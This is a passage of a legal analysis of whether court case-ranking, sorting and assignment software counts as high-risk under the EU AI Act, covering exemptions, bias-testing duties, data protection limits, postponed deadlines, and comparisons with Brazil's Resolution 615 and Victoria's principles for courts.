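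Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, and apply the law to a particular set of facts. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, excludes from the high-risk category "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect how a court decides a particular case, such as anonymising judgments. Neither passage mentions the order in which a court hears its cases.

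The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026. It is only a draft, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say on interpretation. The Commission reads point 8(a) broadly, as covering systems that help with either interpreting or applying the law. A developer can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer.

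A system that falls within point 8(a) may still be exempt under Article 6(3). The exemptions most relevant to ranking cases are for a "narrow procedural task" and for preparatory work before a human assessment. Developers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, but a system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, finances or reliability.

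### Sorting files by subject

The easiest case is software that sorts files by subject, such as the European Commission's example of a system that reads a new claim and classifies it as a contract or inheritance case. Classifying claims this way might count as helping to interpret the facts, but it would be exempt as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption does not apply if the system also recommends whether the claim is admissible, unless it makes only technical checks.

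Brazil's Supreme Court has a tool, VICTOR, that filters appeals by area of law and by whether they meet the constitutional threshold for a hearing, according to *AI in courts and tribunals*, a consultation chapter by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, an Australian advisory body. Under the EU AI Act, a tool that only sorted appeals by area of law would probably be exempt, but one that also applied the threshold would not.

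The EU AI Act might not cover a tool like Colombia's PretorIA, as its developers described it in 2020, because Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

### Predicting importance

The Swiss models that predict which cases will become leading decisions are harder to classify. The Commission gives no example of a court ranking its cases by importance or urgency, and there are reasonable arguments for either classification.

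The argument for treating ranking as office work is that it affects when judges hear a case, not who wins it. The Commission says point 8(a) is not meant to cover the bodies that manage the courts, and that a court acting in an administrative role is not exercising a judicial function. Terzidou (2022), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary*, read the 2021 proposal for the Act as leaving document handling and resource allocation outside the high-risk category, and judges' time is arguably a court's scarcest resource. Annex III is also an exhaustive list that explicitly covers systems that set priorities for emergency services, so legislators could have added court queues if they had wanted to cover them.

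However, the final version of the recital no longer mentions the allocation of resources. A model that predicts legal importance must also identify what is legally significant in the facts, and the Commission says that a system that identifies the relevant legal aspects of a case is likely to be high-risk. If the model does fall within point 8(a), it is unlikely to qualify for an exemption, because the Commission says that scoring or ranking data is not a narrow procedural task and that evaluating a specific case is not preparatory.

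Delay can change the outcome of a case, for example if a witness forgets what happened or an applicant dies. This weakens any argument by the developer that the exemptions apply because a place in the queue doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision.

The office-work reading seems somewhat stronger for a tool that only suggests hearing dates. It is much weaker when the law determines who goes first. Under the Californian rule on early trials, a judge must decide whether an elderly party's health meets a legal test, which is clearly applying the law to facts. Software that helped a judge in the EU apply a similar rule would fall within point 8(a). If it also predicted how long the party would live, that would be profiling, so no exemption would be available. The Commission says that simply classifying people by age is not necessarily profiling, so picking out everyone over 60,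 as Brazil's priority law requires, may not be profiling.

### Sending cases to judges

The Commission does not classify case assignment as high-risk if the system considers only factors such as judges' specialisation, workload and holidays. It says the system could be high-risk if it also assesses whether a single judge or a panel should hear the case.

This is reasonable for a system that spreads work evenly, but a system can affect results without assessing any legal question. If a strict judge specialised in the kind of claim that one group usually brings, matching cases to judges by specialisation would lower that group's success rate. On the Commission's reading, the developer would have no duty under the high-risk rules to check for this effect.

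The Swiss researchers' suggestion of sending critical cases to more experienced judges falls between the Commission's examples. Assigning cases by judges' experience resembles assigning them by specialisation, but the software has to evaluate each case first. Splitting the work between a scoring program and an assignment program might not help the developer, because the Commission treats linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences an individual decision.

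The position is clearer for some government agencies. Annex III has a separate part on migration, and the Commission says that a system is in scope if it triages named individuals by applying past patterns of document fraud to them. An EU ministry that trained a model to rate visa applicants would find it hard to describe this as administrative work. Prosecutors normally come under the part on law enforcement, although they may also count as a judicial authority if they are independent enough.

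### What high-risk status requires on bias

Article 10 of the Act sets rules for the data used to train and test a high-risk system. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed, must examine the data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. If the system doesn't learn from data, these rules apply only to the data used for testing.

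Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure. This could be the most useful requirement for a ranking model because it addresses label bias. A provider that used published decisions as its label would have to state the assumption that publication measures importance, and an auditor could then ask for evidence. The American research on which judges' opinions get published would be a good reason to ask. The Act also draws particular attention to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as a model trained on cases that its own ranking brought forward.

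The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, but the Act doesn't prescribe a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups. This flexibility is sensible because the right measure depends on the task. However, a provider could choose equal accuracy across groups, measured against the court's past choices, and report a perfect score for a model that overlooks the same cases the court overlooked.

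Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. That would rule out a queue that staff couldn't change, but it wouldn't clearly rule out the features that Privacy International criticised in the Home Office's IPIC tool, where staff have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. The Act also doesn't require courts to test how often staff notice a wrong ranking.

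Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to identify the groups it is likely to affect and the specific risks to those groups. This requirement resembles the British equality duty, although the AI Act sets out in more detail what the assessment must contain.

### Measuring a gap without data on the groups

A court can't tell whether its software ranks disabled people's cases lower unless it knows which parties are disabled. But if the court collects that information, someone could leak it or use it to discriminate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation.

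Sex, age and nationality are not on that list. A court can use them to check for bias under the ordinary data protection rules, so lacking special permission doesn't excuse it from comparing women with men. Bias is hardest to check for race and disability. Guessing people's ethnicity from their surnames probably doesn't avoid the restriction, because the Court of Justice has held that data that indirectly reveal sensitive information can also be covered.

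The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to the organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. A court can therefore use it even if its ranking tool counts as office work. The conditions are strict:

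- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The data have technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner.
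- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had asked for similarly strict limits in a joint opinion reported by the National Law Review, saying that such processing should remain strictly necessary and have robust safeguards.

Some of the limits could make audits harder. The US Social Security Administration had an outside company study its fast track by combining the agency's records with other data. A European court wanting to do the same would need to check whether the ban on access by other parties allowed it. Having to delete the data also makes it harder to see whether a gap returns a few years later, although the court could keep the overall figures for each group.

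The words "strictly necessary" might also lead a cautious court to collect too little data. Suppose 5% of parties are disabled, and a model puts 10% of their cases first compared with 16% of everyone else's. In a random sample of 1,000 cases, only about 50 would involve a disabled party. The margin of error on the 6-point gap would be nearly 9 points, so the court couldn't rule out chance. It would need about 2,100 cases to bring the margin below 6 points. A larger sample is more intrusive, but a sample too small to distinguish the gap from chance exposes people's data for little benefit.

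Article 4a permits this kind of testing, but the European Union says explicitly that the extended permission creates no obligation to look for bias. If a court's ranking tool is not high-risk, the court may collect the data under Article 4a, but the AI Act does not require it to. General discrimination law still applies, though a claimant would have trouble proving indirect discrimination if the court had never collected the data.

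### Duties that do not apply yet

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including those in courts, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Article 4a already applies, so providers can begin testing for bias before they have to.

For a system already in use on 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the amendment's preamble, this grace period also covers further copies of the same model. A ministry of justice could therefore introduce a ranking tool in one court in November 2027, install it in others during 2028, and not have to meet the high-risk requirements until August 2030. It isn't obvious whether retraining the tool on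 newer cases would count as a significant design change.

Since the duties don't apply yet, no authority has been able to enforce them against a court. Even when they do, the Act will bar the authorities that supervise AI systems from interfering with courts acting in their judicial capacity. The GDPR similarly prevents data protection authorities from supervising courts in that role. Outsiders therefore have less power to check how courts rank cases if ranking counts as judging, which is also when the strict duties apply. They have more freedom to investigate if it counts as office work, but fewer duties to enforce.

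The Australasian Institute of Judicial Administration has pointed out that the AI Act puts courts' tools under the control of many bodies. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles for responsible and fair use of AI in courts and tribunals* repeats this point and warns that outside assessment could affect judicial independence. A court could reduce the conflict between oversight and independence by publishing its own test results for each group, which would let outsiders examine the ranking without giving them power over it.

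The exempt tools will also be difficult to check because, since the July 2026 amendment, providers no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons for claiming an exemption. They must still register the system in an EU database and keep a written assessment, which national authorities can ask to see. A litigant who searched the database could find out which exemption a provider had claimed for a court's sorting tool, but not why.

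### Brazil: stop using a tool whose bias cannot be removed

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the courts, adopted a stricter rule on bias in Resolution 615 of March 2025. Courts must take preventive measures against discriminatory bias, including continuous validation of their AI tools. If they find bias, they must correct it, and may have to suspend the tool while they do so. If they can't remove the bias, they must stop using the tool, cancel its registration in Sinapses (the judiciary's national AI platform), and report their reasons.

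The Council treats classifying and grouping cases for management purposes as low-risk if a person supervises the work. The resolution's rule on discriminatory bias also covers lower-risk tools, while the EU's main duties apply only to high-risk ones. The resolution also bans systems that rank people by their behaviour, social situation or personality to judge how plausible their claims are. A model that ranks cases by legal importance wouldn't normally do this, but one that predicts success from a claimant's social background might.

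The duty to stop is clear, but it is hard to know when it applies. In the FairLex experiments, no training method consistently closed the gaps in accuracy, and some gaps may have come from real differences between the cases. Courts would have to abandon almost every model if every gap counted as bias, but they might never have to abandon one if only proven discrimination counted, because the evidence is so hard to get. Stopping could also make the sorting less fair if the clerks who took over were more biased than the software. The EU's duty to mitigate bias gives courts more room to weigh such comparisons, but it also makes it easier to keep using a tool whose bias nobody has fixed.

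### Victoria: principles for courts to apply themselves

The Australian state of Victoria has chosen principles over detailed legal duties. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals* (2026) recommends eight principles for the safe use of AI, together with guidelines and training. The Commission wants the courts to apply the principles "where relevant" when making decisions about AI. The County Court has since drawn on the report to issue a practice note for court users and separate guidelines for judges, according to Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI*.

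The Victorian Law Reform Commission suggested banning AI in judicial decision-making (TheLawyerMag, *Victorian Law Reform Commission suggests banning AI use in judicial decision-making*). If choosing which case to hear first counted as a judicial decision, such a ban could rule out software that other courts would treat as an office tool.

In its consultation paper, the Victorian Law Reform Commission said that automating case management would affect procedural fairness less than automating areas where judges make decisions. But it added that people may also need a way to challenge some procedural decisions by court administrators. This would help someone whose urgent case a model had ranked low, if they knew about the ranking.

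The draft principles would have courts find out what data a system learned from and monitor it for bias after they start using it. This would apply to ranking tools too. Yet the Victorian Law Reform Commission's list of specific risks of using AI for electronic filing and case allocation includes data security, over-reliance and a decline in staff skills, but not bias. A court that relied on that list could overlook the possibility that its software was making some groups wait longer.
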